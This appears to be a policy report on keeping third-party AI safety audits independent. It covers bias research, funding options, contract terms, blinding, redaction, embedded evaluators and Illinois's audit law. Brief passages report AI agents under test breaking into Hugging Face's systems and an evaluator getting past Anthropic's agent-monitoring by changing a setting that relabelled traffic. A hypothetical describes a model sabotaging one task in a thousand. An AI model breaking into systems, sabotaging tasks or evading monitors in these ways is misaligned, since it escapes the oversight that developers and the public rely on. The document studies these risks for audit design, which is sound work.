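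*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which researchers recruited forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering a free two-day workshop in exchange for paid consulting. The researchers led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The 108 participants reviewed the same records of four real sexual offenders and scored each man's risk with two established instruments. Nobody had chosen these experts for their views, so the design rules out the explanation that experts differ because each side picks those with outlying views.

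Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias. The effect was bigger on the more subjective instrument, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

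The researchers conclude only that some of the experts were biased, and 0.85 is the top of the range. Still, an expert scoring a file against written criteria does much the same job as a grader with a rubric, and the grader has plenty of room for interpretation in the pathogen test. Few of the psychologists would have called themselves partisans; as Murrie says in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, "nobody thinks they're the hired gun, right?"

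Bias toward the client could affect AI audits either less or more than it affects expert testimony in court. An expert witness knows that she is on one side and that the other side will answer her, which may encourage her to favor her own side, whereas an AI auditor has no such role. But in court the opposing expert favors the other side and can expose the first expert's errors, while a commissioned AI audit usually has no opposing expert. Hiding the client's identity from the graders would help reduce bias in the grading, but the people who negotiate the contract and write the conclusions can't avoid knowing who the client is.

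### Bias without a payment to explain it

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran an experiment with professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each read five short cases in which a company proposed an aggressive treatment of its accounts and the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the accounts 29 per cent of the time and the second 21 per cent.

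That gap is modest, but nobody had really hired these auditors and they gained nothing by approving. They also had unusual reasons for caution. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

The experiment also bears on staged unblinding. Half of the participants decided which accounting treatment was right before saying whether they accepted the company's version, and half did so afterwards. The order made no significant difference. With only 130 auditors, the test could have missed a small benefit, but the result makes sense because auditors who judge before seeing the client's answer still know who the client is.

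In a second experiment, 112 people recruited around two universities played buyers, sellers, or their agents in the sale of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents gave a private valuation that only the experimenters would see, and they earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of a figure set by a panel of finance professors. The panel's figure was $14 million, but sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Because the valuations were private and accuracy earned a bonus, the agents probably believed the numbers they gave.

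The bias didn't differ significantly between agents who received a flat fee, agents who received a share of the client's gain, and agents who hoped the client would reward them with future business. The buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their valuations by $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and their private valuations still followed the client's interest. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

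Payment may still matter. Each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, too few to detect a moderate effect, and $10 of possible future business is a much weaker incentive than a company's survival. These agents had also been advocates before they were judges, which most AI auditors have not. An auditor that first helps a developer improve its tests and later assesses them would be closer to that position. Still, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman give a reason to doubt that a flat fee, or an instruction to be impartial, is enough to prevent bias.

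### Rating agencies

Bond rating agencies have a business model much like a commissioned auditor's. The company that issues the bond usually chooses the agency, pays for the rating, and will return with more bonds if it is satisfied. Duflo and colleagues summarise two 2011 studies of rating agencies. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by pools of loans. They found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business, and that the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

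Neither study was an experiment, and agencies that charge different customers may also use different methods. That alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake. The first study suggests that an AI auditor could cheaply copy the practice of having a senior colleague with no client contact review the findings before publication.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree that bond issuers would pay them upfront. An issuer could then no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

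### What keeps paid auditors honest

If auditors always gave clients the findings they wanted, outsiders would ignore audits and companies would stop buying them. An auditor's signature is valuable because outsiders trust it, so an auditor with many clients risks losing all of them if it lies for one. Investors who relied on a financial auditor's report can also sue the auditor.

Studies of real company accounts give this argument some support. Reynolds and Francis (2000) found that the large American accounting firms did not go easier on the clients that mattered most to a local office, and if anything reported on them more conservatively. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that buying consulting services from an auditor made it less likely to warn that the company might fail. However, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies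 that spent more on such services. All these patterns are hard to interpret because companies choose their auditors and consultants. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that research on financial auditing shows such incentives systematically biasing findings, but the research is less consistent than that.

A long relationship can also make an auditor better at its job. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an auditor's work with a company, when it presumably knew the business least. AI auditors also have a lot to learn about each developer. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluations that lose time to strict usage limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. A team that has worked with the same company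 before will lose less of its limited time to these problems.

I would expect reputation to protect AI audits less well than financial ones.

An accounting firm that approves false accounts risks a public scandal when the company runs out of money. If an AI auditor wrongly reports that a model is below a danger threshold, the mistake may never be discovered unless someone misuses the model and investigators trace the harm to it. That makes *c* small. In Gujarat, even the threat of being struck off had little effect on auditors until someone began checking their readings.

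### Who else could choose and pay

#### A regulator or a random draw

The Gujarat design is the only alternative here with experimental support. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that an auditor who wants another contract has reason to be lenient if the audited company selects it, and to do good work if a public body appoints it. They expect public tendering to be slower and less flexible.

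Specialisation is a bigger obstacle to assigning AI auditors at random. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all qualified to take the same readings. Among AI auditors, Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw could send the wrong people to do the pathogen audit. If the draw included only auditors with expertise in biology, there might be two or three candidates, and the developer could guess the result. Someone would also need the legal power to make a developer open its models to an auditor it hadn't chosen.

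#### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each AI company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared fund, which would select and pay the assessors. On the budgets they used, from $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Money isn't the obstacle, since even the lower figure would buy at least 16 audits at the top of Brundage and colleagues' price range for AAL-1.

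Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund that pays auditors, with advice from industry and civil society, but they look to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start it and provide the first money. A fund removes an auditor's financial dependence on any single developer. Developers as a group may still prefer undemanding auditors, and if contributions are voluntary, they can reduce them after a year of unfavorable findings. A compulsory levy would prevent those cuts but would require legislation.

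#### Governments and donors

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear cybersecurity. They recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those that examine a model's inner workings, and leave more routine testing to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that this could require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. Their study describes who audits what in other industries but doesn't show which arrangement catches more problems.

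When a government pays for audits, the auditor doesn't risk its fee by criticizing the developer, but the government may have other interests, such as the success of its own AI companies. Philanthropy has filled much of the funding gap so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support a whole profession. Neither source of funding helps if the developer still decides who gets access. A publicly funded tester that depends on a company's goodwill for early models could lose that access by writing a harsh report, just as a contractor could lose future work.

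#### Insurers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished in 2026, opposes popular proposals for governments to license private verification organisations and let developers choose among them. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety has to pay for the harm, so it has a financial reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues see the same advantage but think there is too little evidence to recommend any one way of paying auditors.

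An insurer with many clients may also care about harms that no single client would. A post by the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a homeowner who fireproofs her house. She protects her neighbours too but gets nothing for it, whereas a company that insures most of the street benefits from every fireproofed house. A related proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes. The companies might then form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and each would have a reason to monitor its rivals' safety.

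This only works if insurers will sell the coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers lack the data on loss frequency and size that they need to set prices. Some are pulling back. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems.

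Insurers also have no financial incentive to prevent losses above the policy's limit. Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion, and a thorough audit would cut the chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The audit saves the insurer $5 million on average, whether the disaster would do $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. In the second case the audit is worth $500 million to society, but the insurer has no reason to spend more than $5 million on it. CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers can bear, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. That might persuade insurers to enter the market, but they would still ignore losses above their limits when deciding how much to spend on audits.

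Insurers would still need people who can test models. CSIS recommends licensing verification organisations alongside its insurance reforms, so insurance may change who hires the auditor rather than replace the audit.

### Fee limits when there are few developers

A simpler safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Codes of ethics in accounting use thresholds of this kind. With *n* clients paying equal fees, each provides 1/*n* of the income, so a limit of *k* requires

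*n* ≥ 1 ÷ *k*

| Limit on one client's share | Fewest equal clients | Other income needed for each $1 million from the largest client |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 | $5.7 million |
| 10% | 10 | $9 million |

There may be too few developers for an auditor to meet these limits. Brundage and colleagues name six Western developers in discussing who takes part in outside testing: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. An auditor whose income came equally from all six would get 16.7 per cent from each, which would exceed even the looser limit. If only the first three hired it, each would provide a third.

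An auditor could meet the limit by taking grants, government contracts or work for companies that use AI rather than build it. This would be easiest for a large consultancy, because AI audits are a tiny part of its business, and hardest for the small specialist groups that currently know the most about testing frontier models. A strict limit could therefore push work towards less expert auditors.

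Limits on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client might not make the auditor much more independent either. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000 for auditing and consulting combined, which was less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have easily met either limit. But Enron was a very important client to the partners who handled its account. A limit would work better if it applied to the team or office that does the audit, though a specialist team would struggle to meet it because there are so few clients.

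### Shares and job offers

An auditor's staff can have ties to a developer apart from the fees it pays. Koivula and Tlaie note that some assessors may come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares until a certain period has passed. An evaluator with shares in the audited company gains if it does well, but one with shares in a competitor may gain from a harsh report, so a rule that covers only shares in the client leaves out the second conflict. When staff can't sell yet, an auditor can at least require them to disclose their shares and keep them off audits of that company and its direct rivals.

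An auditor's future jobs are harder to deal with because there is nothing to disclose until someone makes an offer. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. They also want standard contract terms, to make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors so that none works with the same company indefinitely.

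All of these rules rely on a small pool of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. If there were 300, and 30 of them arrived from developers each year, a one-year ban on all audit work would keep a tenth of them from auditing. Barring newcomers only from audits of their former employers would leave them free to do other audits, and would still keep them from judging work that they or their friends had done.

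## How much control developers keep over evaluations of their own models

An auditor needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, even if a common fund pays the auditor and its staff hold no shares in any AI company. The developer grants this permission by contract, and outsiders know about these contracts mostly from auditors who have described their own terms. Nobody appears to have measured how changing one term of an AI audit affects its findings, so arguments that a term biases findings usually rely on reasoning about how the term works.

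### Scope, timing and access

A developer can influence an audit before testing starts by deciding what the auditor checks. In the pathogen audit, the contract limits the auditor to checking whether the developer graded 400 responses correctly. The auditor could truthfully confirm every grade even if the model gave dangerous help on a topic that none of the test questions covers.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that confirming some of the developer's own results may be enough when a model is far from a danger threshold. For a model near or above the threshold, it suggests that outside assessors might also apply their own methods. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but the developer's own score usually determines how far from the threshold the model appears to be. A strict rubric could therefore both lower the score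 and justify a narrower audit.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers who choose when outsiders visit may invite them when they expect good results. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the company time to tidy its records. Nuclear and food inspectors can avoid this problem by arriving unannounced. AI developers would find unannounced visits harder to accommodate, because they may need time to vet the visitors, issue them laptops and arrange supervision.

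The contract also determines which version of the model the auditor tests. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it the following April. The two tests used different versions of the model, amounts of computing power and sets of problems, so both scores may be correct. A developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could give the auditor a weaker version.

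A cap on usage favours a clean result when the auditor is looking for rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages its task in one run out of every 1,000. The chance that an auditor sees no sabotage at all is

0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74 with 300 runs, and 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 with 3,000 runs

An auditor that finds no cases of a behaviour in 300 runs can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 per cent. An auditor limited to 300 runs should therefore publish the number of runs beside the result.

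Testers without a firm right to access also have reason to fear retaliation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, and notes that this has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Charnock and colleagues want developers to write such a promise into the contract. Without it, an auditor might skip the tests most likely to annoy the company.

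### Why blinding cannot repair the developer's rubric

Suppose a rubric lists ten criteria, and the tested model meets each of them 90 per cent of the time. Assume also that meeting one criterion doesn't make the model more likely to meet another. If a response must meet all ten to pass, the pass rate is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If eight are enough, the pass rate also includes responses that meet exactly eight or nine:

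P(at least 8) = 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.93

The table applies these invented figures to 400 responses, with a danger threshold of half.

| Criteria needed to pass | Pass rate | Passes out of 400 | Result against the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | 139 | Below |
| At least nine | 74% | 294 | Above |
| At least eight | 93% | 372 | Above |

Graders who never made a mistake would report 139 passes under the strictest rule and 372 under the most lenient, whether or not they were blinded to the developer's grades. If the developer's graders also made no mistakes, the two sides would agree on every response under either rule.

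The choice of rule also affects how capable a model can become before it triggers safeguards. If a response passes by meeting eight of the ten criteria, half of the responses pass once the model meets each criterion about 74 per cent of the time. If a response must meet all ten, the model has to reach about 93 per cent. A developer using the strict rule could improve its model from about 74 to nearly 93 per cent and keep reporting that it was below the threshold.

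In a real test the gap would probably be smaller, because a model that gets one step of a procedure right is more likely to get the next one right. In the extreme case, where a response meets either all the criteria or none, the pass rate is 90 per cent under every rule. The auditor can find out how much the rule matters by having graders mark each criterion separately, then using software to apply all three pass rules to the same marks. A contract that lets the auditor record only "credit" or "no credit" prevents this comparison.

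Separate marks don't help if the criteria are wrong, for instance if they require details that a competent reader could supply. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen.

An auditor with that freedom could misuse it by adjusting the rubric after seeing the responses. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, which sets terms for assessments of medical AI, requires the test cases, guides to expected responses and scoring criteria to be locked before anyone reviews the system's output. Government institutes allow more flexibility. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric after seeing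 early responses, and asks them to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. That flexibility seems better suited to laboratory procedures, where a model may produce a workable method that nobody had anticipated. An auditor could combine the two approaches by publishing scores under both the original and revised rubrics.

### Who sees the questions and the results first

OpenAI funded much of the work on FrontierMath and received the questions, but Epoch did not disclose the funding when it introduced the test in November 2024. It did so in December, around the time OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch staff later said that their contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that they should have pushed harder for transparency. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

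OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. There is no public evidence that it broke the agreement. But a reader comparing o3's score with a rival model's couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it, and the rival's developer hadn't seen the problems.

Epoch's response was a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that does much better on the shared problems than on the held-out ones may have been trained on the shared ones. But a small holdout set can detect only a large difference. With 250 shared problems, 50 held-out ones and a true score of about 25 per cent on both, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points.

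A developer wants its model to score high on mathematics but low on dangerous knowledge, so the risk in a safety audit would be a misleadingly low score. A developer that had the auditor's questions could train the model to refuse those specific questions, and the model might still answer similar ones from a user.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation must protect the secrets of both the developer and the evaluator, and that current methods protect the evaluator's especially poorly. An auditor testing a model through the developer's own servers sends every question to the company it is auditing. The contract can forbid the developer from storing the questions or training on them, but the auditor usually can't check whether the developer complies. The auditor can at least hold back some questions for a later test of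 the same model.

An auditor can't always be kept blind to the developer's results, because reviewing a safety argument requires reading it. In October 2025, for example, METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but questioned some of the reasoning. An auditor doing this kind of review could still ask for the raw evidence first, write down its own estimate of the risk, and only then read the developer's report. This would apply staged unblinding to a whole safety argument instead of a single grade. The contract would have to allow time for this and specify the order in which the auditor receives documents.

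### Who can edit or block a report

Outside testers usually sign non-disclosure agreements. In November 2025, OpenAI said it reviews what testers plan to publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both checks are reasonable. How much control they give the developer depends largely on who decides whether a disputed sentence is inaccurate or merely unwelcome.

How much control developers keep varies between METR's engagements. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, which METR said was not true of its other published reports. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish the *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026 without their approval. However, the report doesn't mark every place where METR left out supporting context.

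Some contracts could go further, with an exit clause that lets the developer block publication entirely. Charnock and colleagues discuss such a clause as a way to persuade reluctant companies to take part, and note that the contract could still require the auditor to disclose the purpose and dates of the work.

That requirement helps readers interpret missing reports. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 audits find a serious problem. Developers block 24 of those 30 reports, along with 7 of the 70 favourable ones to protect trade secrets. Readers then see 69 reports, of which 63 (91 per cent) are favourable. If they don't know about the other 31 audits, they will think developers are doing much better than they are. If they do know, they can infer that a missing report is probably unfavourable, since 24 of the 31 blocked reports (77 per cent) found a serious problem. More generally,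 a missing report is more likely than a published one to be unfavourable whenever developers block a larger share of unfavourable reports than of favourable ones. Readers will miss this if they treat the mere fact of an audit as reassuring, as Charnock and colleagues fear they might.

### What METR and Redwood agreed to

The best-documented contract terms come from an investigation in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the terms, and the table compares them with what Charnock and colleagues recommend for future assessments inside AI companies.

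| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and left out its own investigation and planned fixes | Room to pursue unexpected findings |
| Time | Six days on site, after an initial plan for two | Continuous presence |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning; no chance to question the model involved | The same access as staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
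| Money | No fee; roughly $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | No significant commercial ties and no payment that depends on the findings |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms | Only sensitive information, and never because a finding is unfavourable |
| Editing | METR changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI | Evaluator keeps editorial control |

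The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which was handling an emergency and did more than the original terms required. After METR raised questions in its first draft about how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited the investigators back to clarify those points. After METR described gaps in the data in its second draft, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. METR says the extra material greatly strengthened the report.

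The scope was a more serious limit. METR could tell the public how the agents had behaved during the agreed dates, but it couldn't assess whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly or whether the planned fixes would work. Readers need to know both to judge whether a similar incident could happen again. OpenAI also published its own report, but METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

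METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or a central finding. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others, so readers have to trust its wording for those.

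METR also disclosed that it depends on good working relationships with developers and had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these concerns influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions. Because METR took no fee, this is direct evidence that the prospect of future access can influence an AI auditor without payment. The extent of the influence is harder to determine. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, agents greatly underestimated how much their role had affected their own valuations, so even an honest auditor may underestimate its own bias. But an auditor trying to please its client would be unlikely to volunteer such an admission.

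A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. METR has since also asked for greater access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data.

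### Why developers want control

Developers have good reasons to control some of what auditors do. An auditor testing a model remotely needs credentials, which could be stolen and used to access the model. Instructions for breaking a safeguard would help criminals as much as they help other auditors. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that auditors may be unable to repeat a developer's test exactly if doing so would expose the company's techniques or require infrastructure the company can't share securely.

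Visiting evaluators can accidentally learn trade secrets, for example by overhearing conversations or picking up how engineers approach a problem. Redaction can't remove this knowledge. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They add that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might in some respects be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move there directly.

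An outside audit can expose an AI company to legal risk. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company might likewise have to hand over what an auditor wrote about it. While audits remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them.

Correcting factual errors is the easiest reason to accept for giving developers some control over an evaluation, because outsiders do misread unfamiliar systems. UMass Chan lets applicants correct facts but gives them no control over ratings or conclusions.

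These reasons support control over what information leaves the developer's premises. They give much less support to control over the questions an auditor asks, the rubric it uses or the emphasis of its conclusions. Other fields separate these two kinds of control. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, one side's experts may read the other side's source code on a secured computer at the offices of that side's lawyers, without taking copies. A developer that offers similar access can protect its secrets and still let auditors reach their own conclusions.

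### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to bring evaluators inside their companies on roughly this basis. According to Charnock and colleagues, chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the approach.

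Amodei also proposed limits on redaction: Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a great deal. If an evaluator found that the company's monitoring missed a third of what its AI agents did, the company might well lose customers if the figure were published. The contract would need a rule for findings that are both unfavourable and commercially sensitive.

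Earlier pilots suggest that evaluators working inside a company can find problems they would miss from outside. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The evaluator found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR said this would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The evaluator also found a fault that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

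The pilot shows that inside access can expose faults, but it can't show whether access also made METR more sympathetic to Anthropic. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team for a year may come to trust its explanations and hesitate to embarrass it. Employees may also watch what they say around her or move sensitive discussions to channels she can't see.

Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have long stationed inspectors on site. The United States keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and rotates them so they don't grow too close to the operator. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. These inspectors also have legal authority to be there, so a plant or bank can't remove them because it dislikes their report. AI evaluators work on site only with the developer's permission, which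 gives them a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Charnock et al. suggest that an embedded team's colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review its findings. Research on rating agencies gives this idea some support. Rotating the team's members would also help, though each replacement would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

Working inside a company also makes blinding harder. An evaluator who attends meetings and reads internal messages will soon learn how the developer scored its own model. An auditor could divide the work. Embedded staff would collect the responses and check that they came from the right version of the model, and graders elsewhere would judge them without knowing the developer's score. If the responses are too sensitive to leave the building, the graders could work in a separate room there, with no access to the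 company's messages.

Having the evaluator work inside the developer probably does more good than harm where the main danger is that the developer will hide something or the evaluator will miss it. It helps less with judgements that depend on a rubric, which the evaluator could make from outside without becoming so close to the company. In either case, the evaluator needs a contract that protects its access after an unfavourable finding. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the contract also give evaluators a route to the company's board if managers ignore a serious problem. METR's public account of its Anthropic pilot describes no such procedure, although Anthropic made repairs so quickly that METR may not have needed one.

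### The standards on offer

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum terms that its members can all ask for. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the network's public launch in San Diego, along with a new standard for independent evaluations, known as AEF-1. The forum has since endorsed embedded assessments on certain conditions. As Charnock and colleagues report them, evaluators should:

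- keep full editorial control;
- disclose and manage relevant conflicts of interest;
- avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess;
- refuse payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome.

Whether METR had editorial control in its work at OpenAI depends on how the term is defined. METR wrote its own conclusions and stands by them, but OpenAI could remove any non-public detail that supported them. An evaluator might honestly claim editorial control under those terms, though a reader might reasonably call that control partial. The last condition also leaves a gap, because an evaluator may hope for another invitation even if nobody has promised one.

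The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is looser. It lists independence of judgement, technical rigour and clear methods among the marks of a good assessment, but the Forum says it is describing practices that its members use or have considered, not setting standards. Its members are the companies under assessment. The report is most useful for its detail on how to check a developer's work. The Forum advises replicating results that fall close to a threshold, as the pathogen developer's 46 per cent does, and notes that replication can expose biased scoring methods. It also acknowledges that a reviewer who only examines a test's design can't catch mistakes that appear when someone runs it.

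The government institutes' guidance is the most practical of the three on testing itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the rubric and graders the same when comparing models, check graders for bias, and compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. But the guidance has no section on the auditor's independence or on contract terms, so an auditor could follow all of it and still sign a contract that lets the developer block the report. It also leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

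The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, so that others can judge the quality of an evaluation and repeat it where feasible. UK AISI notes that the Canadian proposal makes exceptions for material such as dangerous chemical and biological test questions. Contract terms rarely fall under those exceptions. Disclosing that the developer chose the rubric, limited the auditor to 300 runs and had the right to approve the text would help readers decide how much to trust the result, without helping anyone make a weapon.

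None of these documents requires a developer to accept better terms. Auditors may still have some bargaining power, because few organisations can do the work. If the leading ones all refused to sign contracts that let the developer block publication, a company that wanted a credible audit would have few alternatives. It could still hire a newer firm that hadn't agreed to the standard, and the leading auditors would then lose access without having changed the terms of the audit.

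## What laws require of an auditor's independence

A law can set some of the terms an auditor works under, so that a developer can't get looser ones by hiring a less demanding firm. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Those audits start in 2028, so nobody can measure their effect yet. The European Union has a voluntary code on outside evaluators and the power to appoint evaluators itself. Two older laws, on online platforms in the EU and hiring software in New York City, have already produced audits, which offer some evidence of how companies behave when the law requires them to hire their own auditor.

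### What Illinois requires

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to put safety duties on large AI developers. The audit rules are in section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They apply to any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first meets this definition if that is later.

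The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with all of section 10, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report with each new model, and to avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is mainly a compliance review, and an auditor could complete it without testing any models.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although critics say AI auditing has no such standards yet. It must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The Act doesn't set up a register or licence for auditors, an idea that California lawmakers have pursued in bills such as AB 1405 and SB 813.

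The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having "a financial interest" in each other, but doesn't define the phrase. It clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, and a developer that owns part of the auditor. It is less clear whether it covers a consulting contract, shares held by one member of the audit team, or free use of the developer's models, which METR received from OpenAI. The Act appears to let an auditor own shares in a rival developer.

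The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. A flat fee meets this condition, although the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it after a harsh report. It can also keep the same auditor indefinitely, because the Act doesn't require rotation. The Act also sets no waiting period for staff who move between the developer and the auditor.

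The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may make the auditor read these on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations;
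- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the names of everyone who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The signature puts one person's reputation behind the report. The rule on staff conflicts is weaker, because it requires the auditor to disclose a conflict but doesn't bar the staff member who has it from working on the audit.

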